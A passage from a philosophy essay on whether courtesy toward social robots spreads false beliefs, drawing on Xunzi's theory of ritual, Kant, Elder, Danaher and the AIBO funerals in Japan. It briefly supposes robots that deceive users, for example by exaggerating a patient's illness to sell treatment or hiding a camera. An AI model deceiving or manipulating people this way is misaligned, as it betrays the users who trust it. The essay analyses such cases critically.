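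This makes deception by robots common. The Sharkeys think it is wrong when it harms individuals or society, regardless of intent, but that some of it is harmless fun. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions that technology creates to stage magic, and the Sharkeys agree that people who know something about robotics can enjoy the illusion while trying to work out how it is done. They are more worried about young children and older people with cognitive limitations, who may not realise that they are seeing an illusion.

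By the Sharkeys' definition, the woman could deceive her grandchild by saying good night to her robot in front of him. Whether this was wrong would depend on how the belief affected him. Sorell and Draper would not consider it wrong, because they think deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for the deceiver's own benefit. The Sharkeys' test is more demanding, but an objector who accepts it still needs evidence of harm.

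### Manipulation through one-sided bonds

One alleged harm is that companies will exploit people's affection. Sharkey and Sharkey cite the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who warned that people form one-way emotional bonds with social robots they trust, and that a company could use these bonds to sell its products. For example, a woman might buy a more expensive service plan because her robot recommends it and she trusts the robot or does not want to disappoint it. The Sharkeys add that children may confide in an internet-connected toy such as Hello Barbie without knowing who else could learn what they say or that someone could use it to influence what they buy.

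The Sharkeys cite a study by Tanaka and colleagues in which toddlers at a day-care centre bonded with a social robot over five months. The commercial motive for exploiting such attachment is obvious, but the study is not evidence that anyone did so with these children.

However, these bonds do not require a false belief about the robot's mind. The Sharkeys themselves note that adults become attached to robot vacuum cleaners and even to remote-controlled bomb disposal robots. A soldier who steers the robot can hardly think that it decides where to go, but a company could exploit his attachment too. Believing that a robot loves her may still make the woman easier to manipulate, since she will expect it to have her interests at heart. But her worst mistake is thinking that the robot is on her side, and that could be false even if it had a rich inner life, just as it could be false of a human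 salesman.

Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac question", after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. Danaher also distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception according to what the misleading signal is about:

- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell her treatment she doesn't need.
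- *Superficial state deception* occurs when a robot signals that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection.
- *Hidden state deception* occurs when a robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has. It might turn its eyes away from someone while recording her with a concealed camera.

The pernicious falsity objection is about beliefs that superficial state deception could produce. Danaher argues that in most cases this is not really deception. He relies on a view he calls "ethical behaviourism", which holds that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has about another's mental states. His partner cannot look inside his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to judge by what he says and does. Danaher thinks people should judge robots in the same way. If a robot consistently behaves as a caring companion would, people should respond as if it cared. He is making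 a claim about evidence and does not say that caring is nothing more than behaviour.

If Danaher is right, premise 2 would be hard to defend for some future robots, because people would have good reason to believe that those robots had minds. The view matters less for a robotic seal, which does very little of what a caring companion does. Even in more capable robots, behaviour can be poor evidence of a mind. If engineers made a robot whimper when it falls because customers find whimpering endearing, that reason explains the whimper without reference to pain, so the whimper is poor evidence of pain. Danaher argues that a robot's lack of biological tissue or a brain should not outweigh consistent behaviour, but this objection is about why engineers gave the robot the behaviour, rather than what the robot is made of.

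Danaher's distinction is useful even to people who reject his behaviourism. The woman may be certain that her robot is a mindless machine and still undress in front of it because its eyes are shut. Telling her about the camera would protect her in a way that persuading her the robot has no feelings would not. Danaher calls hidden state deception betrayal, and considers it especially serious in a robot that acts as a friend or carer because such close relationships involve duties of loyalty. Someone who doubts that a robot can owe loyalty could say instead that the company has betrayed her.

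### Settling for "real enough"

Sherry Turkle worries about what robots do to people's appreciation of each other. In Elder's summary, people may placidly accept robots as "real enough". Sharkey and Sharkey quote Turkle's complaint that such machines offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". They suggest that a child may come to prefer a robot to other children because it always listens, always agrees and puts up with selfishness, and that a child who spends too much time with it will get less practice at the give and take of friendship.

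This could be a serious loss, but it does not always involve a false belief. Someone who says that her robot is "real enough" seems to know that it differs from a person and to have stopped minding. She might still prefer the robot's company even if an objector corrected every mistake she made about its mind. A child who thinks the robot is fond of him is a better example for premise 3, because he may see no need to look for another friend.

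The Sharkeys acknowledge that there is little clear evidence that long-term contact with robot companions harms children. An experiment that gave children only robots for company would be unlikely to get ethical approval. For babies left with robots for long periods, the Sharkeys use indirect evidence from children in Romanian orphanages who lacked human contact, and from Harry Harlow's experiments, which left infant monkeys with artificial "mothers" of wire or cloth. These cases are evidence that infants need care, but not evidence about false beliefs, because a monkey raised without a mother is deprived whatever it believes about the artificial one.

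A robot may also add to human company instead of replacing it. Even Sparrow grants that robot pets could plausibly help people meet others by giving them something to talk about, as real pets do. Much depends on the family. The Sharkeys fear that relatives will assume a robot is meeting an old woman's social needs and will visit her less. She would be worse off, but the relatives' mistake would be about her needs, and they could make it even if they believed the robot had no mind.

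### Blaming the machine

Elder cites Joanna Bryson's *Robots should be slaves* (2010) for the worry that people will blame robots for the failures of those who make and operate them. Suppose a care robot drops a patient, and the staff say it "decided" to let go. If everyone accepts this, nobody may ask whether the company sold a robot with a faulty sensor. The patient might receive no compensation, and the same fault could injure somebody else.

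Researchers sometimes encourage this way of talking. Sharkey and Sharkey criticise a 2012 report by Ronald Arkin and colleagues for saying that robots had deceived an observer about the route they had taken. A programmer had hand-coded the deceptive behaviour, so the Sharkeys hold the programmer responsible.

But believing that something has a mind does not normally excuse the people in charge of it. Dogs have minds, and their owners can still be liable for bites. To excuse the company, people would also have to believe that the robot was a responsible agent and that its makers had done nothing wrong. The belief that the robot is responsible is about its agency, whereas courtesy and comfort seem more closely connected with its supposed feelings. People can also blame a robot without treating it considerately, as when a man kicks his robot for dropping a cup.

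Mistakes about what a robot understands are more dangerous. The Sharkeys ask whether a robot minding a child could tell if the child was picking up scissors for a craft project or poking them into a toaster. Better software may solve that problem, but a parent who overestimates the robot's understanding may still endanger her child by leaving it in charge. She needs accurate information about what the robot can do, and she could have that while still saying "please" to it.

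### Harmful errors and harmless ones

We can check whether a false belief is harmful by imagining the same person with the same robot but without the belief, and asking whether anyone's life would go better.

Falsely believing that a robot can feel is sometimes clearly harmful. In another footnote, Sparrow imagines someone running into a burning house to rescue a robot dog. If she thinks the dog will suffer, her mistake could kill her. More ordinarily, the belief could cause worry. The Sharkeys suggest that vulnerable adults could become anxious about their robot companions, and a man might put off going into hospital because he thought his robot seal would be lonely. These are better examples of pernicious falsity than the service plan or the missing visitors, because the harm comes directly from the belief that the robot can feel.

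In other cases, correcting the false belief would make nobody better off. Suppose a man thinks that his robot vacuum cleaner enjoys its work, and is pleased for it. If he stopped believing this, he would have one fewer false belief, but his life would otherwise go on as before. Sparrow could still say that the man had failed in a weak duty to himself, but that would make the belief a fault rather than a harm. The belief could become harmful later if the machine broke down and he spent his heating money on repairing it out of pity.

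Whether such a belief is harmful therefore depends on who holds it and what it leads them to do. If the woman's grandchild falsely believes that her robot dislikes being kicked, the most likely result is that he will not kick it.

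## How can a ritual be artificial without being false?

Long before robots existed, critics complained that people who hold funerals and observe good manners are only pretending. Elder answers the objection about robots by drawing on the Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who agreed that ritual is artificial and thought people were better for it.

### Xunzi on ritual and artifice

Xunzi ("Master Xun") taught in the third century BCE, late in the Warring States period, when rival states were fighting for control of China. Later readers remembered him mainly for saying that human nature is bad. By this he meant that people are born with desires but no sense of when to stop, not that they enjoy doing wrong. If everyone simply follows their desires, they fight over what they want, and the fighting makes them poor. In his account, ancient kings established *li* (ritual) to prevent this.

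*Li* is the Confucian term for ritual, etiquette and other structured social practices that shape character. In *The Limitations of Ritual Propriety*, Fraser (2012) notes that Xunzi's rules extend to diet, tone of voice and the way a person walks. The rules required someone in mourning to move out of the house into a small hut, eat only thin gruel, and sleep on a mat of twigs with an earthen pillow.

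Xunzi uses the word *wei*, or artifice, for the traits and habits that people add to their nature by deliberate effort. He compares an untrained person to crooked wood, which a carpenter has to steam and press straight. He says that "what is good is artifice", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*. *Wei* can also mean "false". Stohr (2016), in *Viewing Manners Through a Wider Lens*, quotes Paul Kjellberg's suggestion that Xunzi chose the word to emphasise that moral conduct begins as an effort to act against one's inclinations, not as a sincere expression of feeling.

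The feeling that goes with a ritual may come only after practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* compares a student of ritual to a child who practises the piano because her parents take her out for ice cream after each lesson, and who years later plays for its own sake. While she still plays for the ice cream, she is not lying about loving music, because someone who practises a scale is not claiming to love music.

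Olberding's 2015 article, which Elder discusses, compares etiquette with a house. A house is artificial, but people build houses because they are naturally vulnerable to cold and rain, and nobody calls a house false for being artificial. The comparison is a good answer to the view that artificial things are bad in themselves. It is less helpful against the charge of pretence, because people use bows and letters of condolence to express something, which they don't normally do with houses.

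### What critics mean by "artificial"

Berninger separates four complaints that critics make when they call manners artificial:

1. Manners take effort, whereas good behaviour ought to be spontaneous.
2. Manners are insincere, because polite people hide what they really feel.
3. Manners go against human nature.
4. Manners are arbitrary, because they draw distinctions that have no basis in fact.

Only the complaint about insincerity concerns falsity. Playing the violin takes effort and does not come naturally, and the rule that people drive on the left is arbitrary, but neither is false. An arbitrary distinction can mislead people, as when a host gives an undeserving guest the place of honour and the others assume he has earned it. But the problem then is that the host has conveyed something untrue, which is the complaint about insincerity.

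Xunzi cares whether people are sincere, although Berninger argues that he is not concerned with insincerity because he values manners for the order they create. In *Xunzi Excerpts* (John Knoblock's translation), he says that nothing is better than truthfulness for nurturing the mind. Berninger herself quotes his criticism of mourners who take their displays to extremes for ulterior purposes.

Other Confucians had the same worry. In a story from the *Liji*, or *Record of Rites*, an early Confucian collection, a minister named Meng Jing-zi has to mourn a duke whose house he was notoriously on bad terms with (*Tan Gong II*, James Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project). The rule is to eat gruel. Meng says that he could starve himself until he looked emaciated, but people would doubt his sincerity, so he will eat rice as usual.

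### Kant on politeness

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that lying is always wrong, but he accepted polite phrases that people don't mean. In a passage from his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* that Berninger quotes, he says that civilised people are actors who put on affection and respect "without deceiving anyone at all", because everyone understands that nobody means it sincerely. Stohr finds the same idea in Kant's *Doctrine of Virtue*, where he calls the social graces a beautiful illusion that resembles virtue. Kant also thinks that people who show each other empty signs of respect gradually come to feel real respect.

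Kant's defence relies on a distinction between deceit, which stops working once the victim learns the truth, and illusion, which persists. Berninger's example of deceit is an escaped criminal in a police uniform, who no longer looks like a policeman to someone who discovers who he is. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Kant thinks politeness is like this illusion. A guest may know that his host says "How lovely to see you" to everybody and still enjoy hearing it.

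The distinction matters to Kant because, on Christine Korsgaard's reading, which Berninger follows, he condemns lies for treating the victim in a way that she cannot agree to. If she doesn't know about the lie, she has no chance to agree, and if she does know, it no longer deceives her. People can agree to politeness, since they know what is going on and still treat one another politely.

However, people are safe from an illusion only if they know about it. Someone who has never measured the lines believes that one is longer. Similarly, if a host says "Do stay a little longer" and a foreign visitor who doesn't know the convention takes his coat off again, he has a false belief, although the same words would not have misled the neighbours. He would still find the words pleasant after learning the truth, but until then he is deceived. Kant's defence therefore depends on everyone understanding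 the convention, and children and newcomers may not. He seems to recognise this when he compares social virtue to small change and says that it is a child who takes it for real gold.

Politeness can also mislead people about either the giver or the recipient. Someone who sends insincere condolences misrepresents her own feelings, but the pernicious falsity objection concerns the recipient. Funerals are a closer comparison, because mourners may feel everything they express to the dead person, who cannot hear them.

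### The corpse and the person

When a man dies at home, his body is both the father his daughter is grieving for and a decaying object she will soon have to get out of the house. Olberding reads Xunzi's account of funerals as a response to this conflict. In Berninger's summary, mourners want to take care of the person but also to flee from the corpse. Xunzi worries that their disgust will be stronger than their wish to care for the person. In chapter 19, he says that if nobody adorns the dead, they become ugly, and then people do not grieve for them.

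Zi-you relies on the same psychology in a conversation in *Tan Gong II*. You-zi tells him that he has long wanted to abolish the custom of leaping in mourning, because sincere sorrow should be enough. Zi-you replies that people feel disgust at a corpse and turn away from it because it is helpless. Mourners therefore wrap it in a shroud and decorate the coffin with curtains and plumes. They also set out food before and after the burial, although nobody has ever seen the dead eat it. Zi-you says people have kept up these customs since the earliest times so that they will not turn against their dead.

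None of this requires the daughter to believe anything false. The shroud hides how her father's body looks, but she knows what is under it and why she put it there. Her grief and disgust are both real, and she uses the ritual to keep the disgust from driving out the grief.

Olberding thinks ordinary manners work in a similar way. People who openly display their baser needs put others off and make cooperation harder. A hungry dinner guest who waits until everyone has a plate spares the others the sight of him grabbing food, without making them believe he isn't hungry.

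### Grave goods that nobody can use

Besides covering the body, Xunzi's mourners wash the dead man's hair, trim his nails, put food in his mouth and furnish his tomb with household objects, as if he were still alive. These acts look much more like pretending, but in Xunzi's description the mourners deliberately leave the pretence incomplete. They put a sash on the body without fastening it, and the rice they put in the mouth is raw. The wine jars are empty, the zithers are strung but not tuned, and the carriage is buried without its horses, which the mourners take home.

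According to Xunzi, mourners bury the objects to give the impression that the dead man has only moved house, and leave them unusable to make clear that nobody will use them. He thinks both help bring out the mourners' grief. This is plausible, since a tomb with a tuned zither and a harnessed horse might suggest that the man was about to set off somewhere, while a bare pit might suggest that nobody minded losing him.

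Confucius gives a similar explanation in *Liji Excerpts*. He says it would be unloving to treat the dead as entirely dead and unwise to treat them as entirely alive. Mourners avoid both mistakes by burying lutes that are strung but out of tune. In *Tan Gong II*, he also approves of burying straw figures but condemns wooden ones, which Legge calls automata, because he fears they could lead to the burial of living people.

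Xunzi also sets limits, calling it delusion to deprive the living in order to give more to the dead. A family that buried a few empty jars would be acting as if their father still needed wine, but if they buried their winter grain and went hungry, they would be acting like people who really believed he needed to eat.

Early Chinese thinkers disagreed about whether the dead are conscious, and Goldin's *The Consciousness of the Dead as a Philosophical Problem in Ancient China* collects their arguments. In one story, the exiled ruler of Wei wants a priest to tell the spirits that he is innocent. Lady Ding, his father's widow, objects that if there are no spirits, there is nobody to tell, and if there are, nobody can deceive them.

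Xunzi thinks people should respect the dead even though the dead lack awareness. He condemns those who are generous to the living and stingy with the dead, because they respect those who have awareness and slight those who lack it. But a dead father was once aware, and his children may owe him a great deal, so it would take a further argument to show that people should respect things that have never had minds.

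### Guest rites without guests

Mozi, who founded a rival school to the Confucians, died some eighty years before Xunzi was born, but his objection also applies to Xunzi's view. In the *Mozi*, a Confucian named Gongmengzi says that there are no ghosts or spirits, but that a gentleman must learn the rites of sacrifice. Mozi replies that this is like learning the rites for receiving guests when there are no guests, or making a fishing net when there are no fish. Mozi believed in spirits, and in an extract in Macmillan's *Mozi and Xunzi on Divine Response*, he warns people to act sincerely even in dark and distant places, because the spirits will see them.

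A fishing net is useless without fish because its only purpose is to catch them, but Xunzi thinks sacrifice serves to express feeling. He observes that a loyal minister or a devoted son may be enjoying himself in good company when grief for the dead suddenly overcomes him. Sacrifice gives him a way to express this grief, which remains frustrated if it has no outlet.

Xunzi describes the sacrifice as a visit. In a passage Seiwert introduces in *Xunzi*, the host presents each dish as though someone were going to taste it. When the guests leave, he bows them out, changes his clothes, and weeps as though someone had left with them. He performs these guest rites because the person he most wants to see is absent.

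Mozi could reply that a grieving man can simply weep. Confucius considers a case like this in *Liji Excerpts*, where a man cries like a child after his mother's death. He says this is certainly grief, but it would be hard to keep up, and people need rules they can continue and hand down. A shared form also lets others join in and sets a point at which the mourner may stop. Whether such a form helps people cope with grief is an empirical question, which Xunzi and Confucius answer only from their own observation.

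### Zhuangzi's case against funerals

The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist collection, contains a more radical objection. When Zhuangzi is dying, his followers plan a lavish burial, and he tells them that heaven and earth will do for a coffin. They say they fear that crows and kites will eat him. He answers that ants will eat him if he is buried, and asks why they want to rob the birds to feed the ants.

Zhuangzi is right that burial will not save his body. But Xunzi defends funerals for the sake of the mourners, who would otherwise have to watch birds eat the body. Zhuangzi might reply that they should learn not to mind. In another story, a friend finds him singing and drumming on a tub after his wife's death. He explains that he grieved at first, then reflected that her death was a change like the change of the seasons. If he had to reason himself out of his grief, his calm was also the product of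 deliberate effort. A critic may still prefer that calm to a funeral, but not on the ground that funerals are artificial.

The *Zhuangzi* is more persuasive as a criticism of how much ritual Xunzi wanted. Fraser compares ritual with grammar. Rules of grammar don't explain why people can communicate, since people must already be able to communicate to develop them. Similarly, he argues, people's ability to pick up shared practices probably explains social order better than any official code of ritual. He concludes that ritual is indispensable but should be less rigid and more spontaneous than Xunzi would allow.

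Someone can accept Fraser's conclusion and still agree with Xunzi about why mourners leave the zither untuned. They can also reject the rules of rank that gave the king seven layers of coffin and required a criminal's family to bury him at night. Those rules may well be unjust, but that doesn't make them false.

### Who knows that the rain sacrifice is ornament?

Everyone who looks into the tomb can see that the jars are empty, but Xunzi's discussion of the rain sacrifice in chapter 17 is more awkward for his defenders. If people pray for rain and it rains, he says, this means nothing, because it also rains when nobody has prayed. He denies that people can get results by praying in a drought or consulting oracles before important decisions. The gentleman regards these ceremonies as *wen*, usually translated "ornament", while the common people think that spirits are involved. Xunzi calls the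 first view fortunate and the second unfortunate.

In Patricia Ebrey's translation, in Chinese Cultural Studies' *Selections From Xunzi*, Xunzi says that the ceremonies are "just decoration". *Wen*, the word translated as "decoration", is broader than the English phrase, which makes the ceremonies sound trivial. Seiwert explains *wen* here as cultural practice, in contrast to religious practice.

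Seiwert also says that Xunzi considered the popular belief incorrect, so Xunzi knew that much of the audience misunderstood a ceremony he wanted to keep. Kant's defence of politeness doesn't apply here, because it requires everyone to understand. Sharkey and Sharkey use a definition of deception that doesn't require any intention to mislead. By that definition, officials who pray for rain may be deceiving the farmers who watch them.

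How serious this is depends partly on how the ceremony helps people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that officials must still pray because of the effect on people. If the farmers are calmer only because they think a spirit has heard them, the benefit depends on their false belief. But they may be calmer because the district has come together and they have seen that the officials take the drought seriously, and that benefit could last even after they learned the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Xunzi to value such ceremonies for their beauty and the social cohesion they promote, neither of which requires a belief in spirits.

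The belief can also do harm. Xunzi argues in the same chapter that drought cannot cause famine where people manage their farms and supplies well, so a village that relied on sacrifice and neglected its stores would risk famine. Belief in spirits could threaten lives more directly. Goldin retells a story in which Lord Jing of Qi falls ill and intends to execute his priests to show the ancestral spirits that he is punishing irreverent service. An adviser objects that nobody can fool the spirits like this.

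In Xunzi's defence, the ritual probably did not create the belief in ghosts. Goldin shows that this belief was widespread in early China, and he mentions researchers who think such beliefs come naturally to humans. Xunzi also tries to correct the mistake by pointing out that it rains without prayer. He thinks anyone can in principle understand this, but he does not expect many to make the effort. In chapter 19 he says that only sages fully understand sacrifice and that the common people think it serves ghosts. He proposes no remedy there, so he knowingly leaves much of the populace in error.

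The gentleman at the rain sacrifice still shows that someone can perform a ritual without a false belief. But the farmer next to him has nothing like the untuned zither to show him how to understand it. Even the zither doesn't rule out a false belief, since a mourner might suppose that ghosts can play it. An official who wanted the farmers to understand the sacrifice as he did would have to explain it to them, and he could start by asking them to store grain whether or not he prayed.

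## How does the Confucian defence of ritual apply to robots?

Xunzi thought that rituals could shape people's feelings without misleading those who understood them. Elder argues that considerate treatment of robots can do the same. Her argument has four steps:

1. Social robots, like music, stir people's feelings whether or not people choose to be moved.
2. Like corpses, they resemble people without being conscious.
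3. Ritual can improve how people respond to such things, even when everyone knows that the things are not conscious.
4. Considerate treatment of robots can therefore cultivate people's social dispositions without giving them a false belief.

The conclusion is only that people *can* be considerate to a robot without spreading falsehood. This is a reply to the view that such consideration must spread falsehood, but someone who thinks it usually does could accept all four steps of the argument.

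### Music and corpses

Confucius valued music partly because it affects people before they think about it. Elder quotes his follower Mencius, who says that joy makes people dance and wave their arms without realizing it. She uses a comparison with music to answer the worry that robots manipulate people. Robots do stir feelings that people don't choose to have, but drums do too, and people don't distrust drums for that reason alone.

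But Confucius did not approve of all music. He preferred the ancient Shao and Wu music to the seductive Zheng music of his time. When he visited a town where the administrator had everyone playing music, he compared this to killing a chicken with an ox-cleaver. A Confucian could likewise object to a robot that whimpers to sell its owner a service plan, or to parents who make their children bow to the vacuum cleaner.

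The comparison with music does not address false beliefs, because people who dance to a tune are not tempted to think it has feelings. Corpses are a better comparison, since a daughter who looks at her father's body still sees his face. Elder thinks it is good for her to identify the body with him, as long as she also accepts that he is gone. Similarly, people can respond to a robot with empathy while accepting that it lacks a person's inner states.

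But corpses and robots arouse different feelings. Xunzi's funerals restrain disgust, whereas a robot with large eyes attracts affection from the start, so a ritual for robots would have to direct that affection and sometimes limit it. Elder's account allows for this. She cites Mencius's comparison of moral feelings to sprouts, which need pruning as well as feeding. She also considers a more detached attitude, which treats emotions like small, excitable dogs: a sensible owner checks why they are barking but does not assume there is a burglar. She prefers the Confucian approach because it tries to train the emotions themselves.

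Saying thank you to the robot before bed might be a ritual of this kind. It gives the woman a small, fixed way to express her fondness for it. Whether it also makes her kinder to people is an empirical question.

### Respecting a role without overrating its occupant

Confucian ethics assigns duties to people according to their roles, such as parent, child or teacher. Elder's example is the sage-king Shun, whose parents repeatedly tried to kill him. Confucian writers thought that he still owed them something as their son, but also that he had to protect himself. When he wanted to marry, custom required him to ask for their approval. They would have refused just to hurt him, and he would have had to obey and would have resented them. So he married without asking, to preserve what affection he still had for them. Shun respected their role as parents without holding false beliefs about what they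 were like.

Elder thinks people can take the same attitude to a robot in a role that humans also fill, such as caregiver or housemate. An old man can thank the robot that brings his tablets, much as he would thank a nurse, and still phone his daughter when he is frightened, because he knows the robot cannot worry about him.

One difficulty is that it is unclear whether a robot can be a caregiver at all, whereas Shun's parents really were his parents. Confucians hold that people should use the names of roles correctly, a doctrine called *zhengming*, or the rectification of names. Elder raises this problem herself in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, a later paper about shame. She replies that Confucians understand persons partly through their roles, so it might beg the question to exclude robots from roles because they are not persons. She adds that even if robots cannot fully occupy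 a role, they may occupy a "cartoonish or iconic" form of it. This seems right as far as it goes, but recognising a role in this form does not mean expecting what the real role provides, as when a child recognises a cartoon policeman without expecting his help.

The later paper also describes evidence that people can respond to a role without seeing a person in it. Students often take a teacher's criticism of a draft as a personal attack and change very little. When they thought the comments came from an automated reader, they rewrote more and resented the criticism less. In another study, language students with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on but improved significantly later, and the researchers suspected they were more willing to risk mistakes in front of a robot. If the students had believed the machine looked down on them, they would presumably have been as embarrassed as they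 were with a teacher.

Other experiments suggest that people do not always distinguish the role from the person. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes studies in which someone tells a robot to destroy a computer, and the robot asks only which of two computers to destroy. After reading or watching this exchange, participants believed more strongly that the robot would consider the destruction permissible, and they considered it more permissible themselves. They had attributed a moral opinion to the robot because of a clarifying question. The result does not directly concern beliefs about pain or affection, but it does suggest that giving a robot a role can lead people to attribute more to it than they should.

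### Funerals for bomb-disposal robots and robot dogs

Elder ends her article with the funerals that American soldiers have held for their robots, some of which had saved lives by detecting bombs. The researcher Julie Carpenter documented these funerals. Elder says that the ceremony makes no difference to the "guest of honor", but it lets the soldiers acknowledge what the robot did for them and express their attachment to it. Xunzi says something similar about sacrifices to the dead.

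Soldiers who operate a robot are unlikely to think that it suffered in the explosion, so Elder's example illustrates how a robot's funeral could be free of false belief. But it does not establish that these funerals were free of it, because Elder does not report what the soldiers said or believed.

The funerals held in Japan for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are better documented. Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006 and later stopped supporting it. *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) reports that a repair company called A-Fun could mend the robots only with parts from other AIBOs. Its founder, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, came to think of the robots used for parts as organ donors, and out of respect for their owners he arranged funerals before taking them apart. The first, in 2015, was for 17 robots at Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple near Tokyo. By April 2018, about 800 robots had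 been given funerals.

The anthropologists White and Katsuno describe the spring 2018 service in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*. A white cloth covered the altar, where 109 robots sat in rows facing about fifty people. The priest, Bungen Oi, chanted from the Lotus Sutra and walked along the rows waving prayer beads to free the robots' spirits from their bodies. A small humanoid robot recited the closing sutra. After these services, A-Fun's employees, who outnumber the owners, pack the robots into boxes and take them away for parts.

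Like a burial, the ceremony helps people part with something they think of as a companion but that is also an object somebody has to dispose of. Norimatsu says he wants to return the souls to the owners and make the robot a machine again, so that he can use its parts (The Jakarta Post, 2018). One owner wrote that it was a relief to know there would be a prayer for AIBO.

These people talk about souls, but that doesn't mean they believe robots have feelings, which is the kind of belief that worries the objector. Oi told reporters that "All things have a bit of soul," but Burch also quotes him as saying that AIBO is a machine without feelings, which acts as a mirror for human emotions. These remarks are consistent. Oi also cites a Buddhist teaching that mountains and rivers have Buddha-nature, and someone can accept this without thinking that a mountain gets lonely. Others seem to hold their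 beliefs about spirits rather lightly. A technology consultant told White and Katsuno that he thinks his possessions have spirits "because I want to think so", which isn't a reason people usually give for thinking that a dog feels pain.

White and Katsuno nevertheless argue that the people they met do more than act "as if" AIBO were alive, and that they enjoy leaving open whether it is artificial, alive or both. This makes the Japanese funerals an awkward example for Elder, who is defending an openly artificial practice. Someone who leaves the question open has no false belief, but she is not clear about what the robot is. The offerings may make this clearer to her. According to *Japan's Robots*, an article on Nippon.com, Oi at first put flowers and fruit on the altar, but later added pliers, wire clippers and circuit testers. These tools are somewhat like Xunzi's untuned zithers, since they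 are suited to a machine rather than a real dog.

### When is it fair to ask what a robot is?

The title of Elder's article, *How could you even ask that?*, is what one person in an imagined quarrel says when another challenges his standing, perhaps by asking whether he is honest. He is evading the question if he has been behaving suspiciously, but otherwise his indignation may be fair, because people can hardly have a conversation without some trust in one another. Elder thinks that challenging a robot's standing can also be fair or unfair, depending on the circumstances.

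She is partly responding to Coeckelbergh and the philosopher David Gunkel, who are suspicious of such challenges. *Facing Animals* (Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2014) argues that deciding which animals are sentient is already a moral act, because it determines who belongs to the moral community and what people may treat as a mere thing. They recall that Odysseus hanged a dozen slave-girls when he came home from Troy, and that his society saw nothing wrong in this because the girls were property. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) applies the same reasoning to machines. In their view, people first decide how to treat others and then "find" the properties that justify the decision. Someone who demands proof of a robot's consciousness before treating it decently may be repeating an old pattern of exclusion.

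The history is a good reason to be suspicious of tests designed by people who benefit when others fail them. But the slave-girls would have been better off if somebody had honestly asked whether they could suffer. They were harmed because everyone treated the question as settled. People can also treat a robot gently while they ask what it is.

Elder replies that people can doubt one another's sincerity and still treat one another as people. She also points to the Confucian virtue of *xin*, which requires a person's deeds to match her words. Critics including Nyholm have similarly objected that mental properties still matter to how people should treat one another. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh repeat Coeckelbergh's earlier point that properties matter as people experience them. That may be enough to explain why the woman is fond of her robot, but if she is about to leave it in charge of her grandchild,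 she needs to know what it can do, however it appears to her.

Elder says it is hard to draw clear lines between fair and unfair challenges, and gives no rule for doing so. Her examples suggest judging a challenge by what depends on the answer. Before the woman gives up evenings with her friends for the robot, or tells it her secrets, she should ask whether it can care about her and who controls it. A visitor who interrupts the soldiers' funeral to announce that the robot can't hear them is merely being rude, since nothing they are doing depends on its hearing them, and he can ask about it afterwards.

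### Things that were never persons

Unlike a corpse, a robot was never a person. It is also a product, and its designers may have intended it to arouse the feelings that the ritual is supposed to shape, whereas nobody designed the corpse to make the daughter grieve. White and Katsuno report that Sony's engineers set out to give AIBO a "sense of life". The engineers rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that AIBO would love its owners and sometimes say nasty things to them.

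In reply to the first point, Elder could cite rites for things that have never been alive. Since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, people in Japan have held memorial services for worn-out sewing needles. A seamstress may honour a needle for its years of use, and soldiers may honour a robot for the bombs it found. Such things matter because of their part in somebody's life, and they don't need minds to matter in this way. But this reply makes respect depend on a shared history, so it gives little reason to respect a new robot.

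The point about design is harder to answer. Composers also design music to move people, and Elder acknowledges that technologies which cultivate emotion are open to abuse. But a robot, unlike a song, can stay in a home for years and recommend purchases. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that the AIBO ceremonies had helped his company and contributed to Sony's decision to bring the robot back in 2018. There was nothing sinister about this, since Sony had programmed AIBO with four stages of life, from infancy to adulthood, and the owners added death. However, another company could make funerals part of its business plan before selling any robots.

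The objection about design does not apply to a bomb-disposal robot, which nobody built to be lovable. Elder's argument is therefore more convincing when people come to care about a machine by working with it than when a company sells the machine as a friend.

### Practice as a justification and as a motive

Elder thinks that treating robots considerately is worthwhile partly because it cultivates people's social dispositions. But she says this cannot be their motive for doing it. Someone who sees the robot as a mere tool for practising kindness is practising the use of tools, and treating people as tools is one of the failings that the practice is meant to correct. If a man visits a sick friend only to become more compassionate, the friend would be hurt to find this out, and the visits probably would not make the man much more compassionate.

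What, then, should the woman's motive be? If she shouldn't thank her robot for the sake of practice, and can't thank it for its own good because it has no good, an objector may suspect that only a false belief could motivate her. Or perhaps thanking robots works only while people don't think about why it is worthwhile. Then she would be like the farmers at Xunzi's rain sacrifice, who benefit from a ceremony they misunderstand.

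However, people often do something for one reason and justify it by another without deceiving anybody. Someone who joins a weekly football game for her health still tries to score, and she would play badly if she kept thinking about her heart. She can tell a friend afterwards that she plays to keep fit, and try just as hard to score next week. Similarly, the daughter arranges the shroud for her father's sake, even if she has read Xunzi and agrees that funerals are for the living. The woman who thanks her robot may do so out of fondness, or because it feels wrong not to acknowledge good work, and neither reason requires her to believe that the robot is pleased.

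This answers the charge that the practice must rely on ignorance, but some of the difficulty remains. The footballer really can score, but the woman can't do anything for the robot's sake if it has no welfare. She has to respond to it as she would to a character in a story. If she mumbles her thanks out of habit, she may not be cultivating anything. So the practice would most benefit people who respond to the robot with real feeling, who may also be the most likely to forget that the character is imaginary.

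### Valuing a robot for its own sake

Towards the end of her article, Elder says we should take those who cannot complain, which in context includes robots, to be "intrinsically valuable in our lived experiences". If robots have no intrinsic value, she seems to be replacing a false belief about their minds with a false belief about their value.

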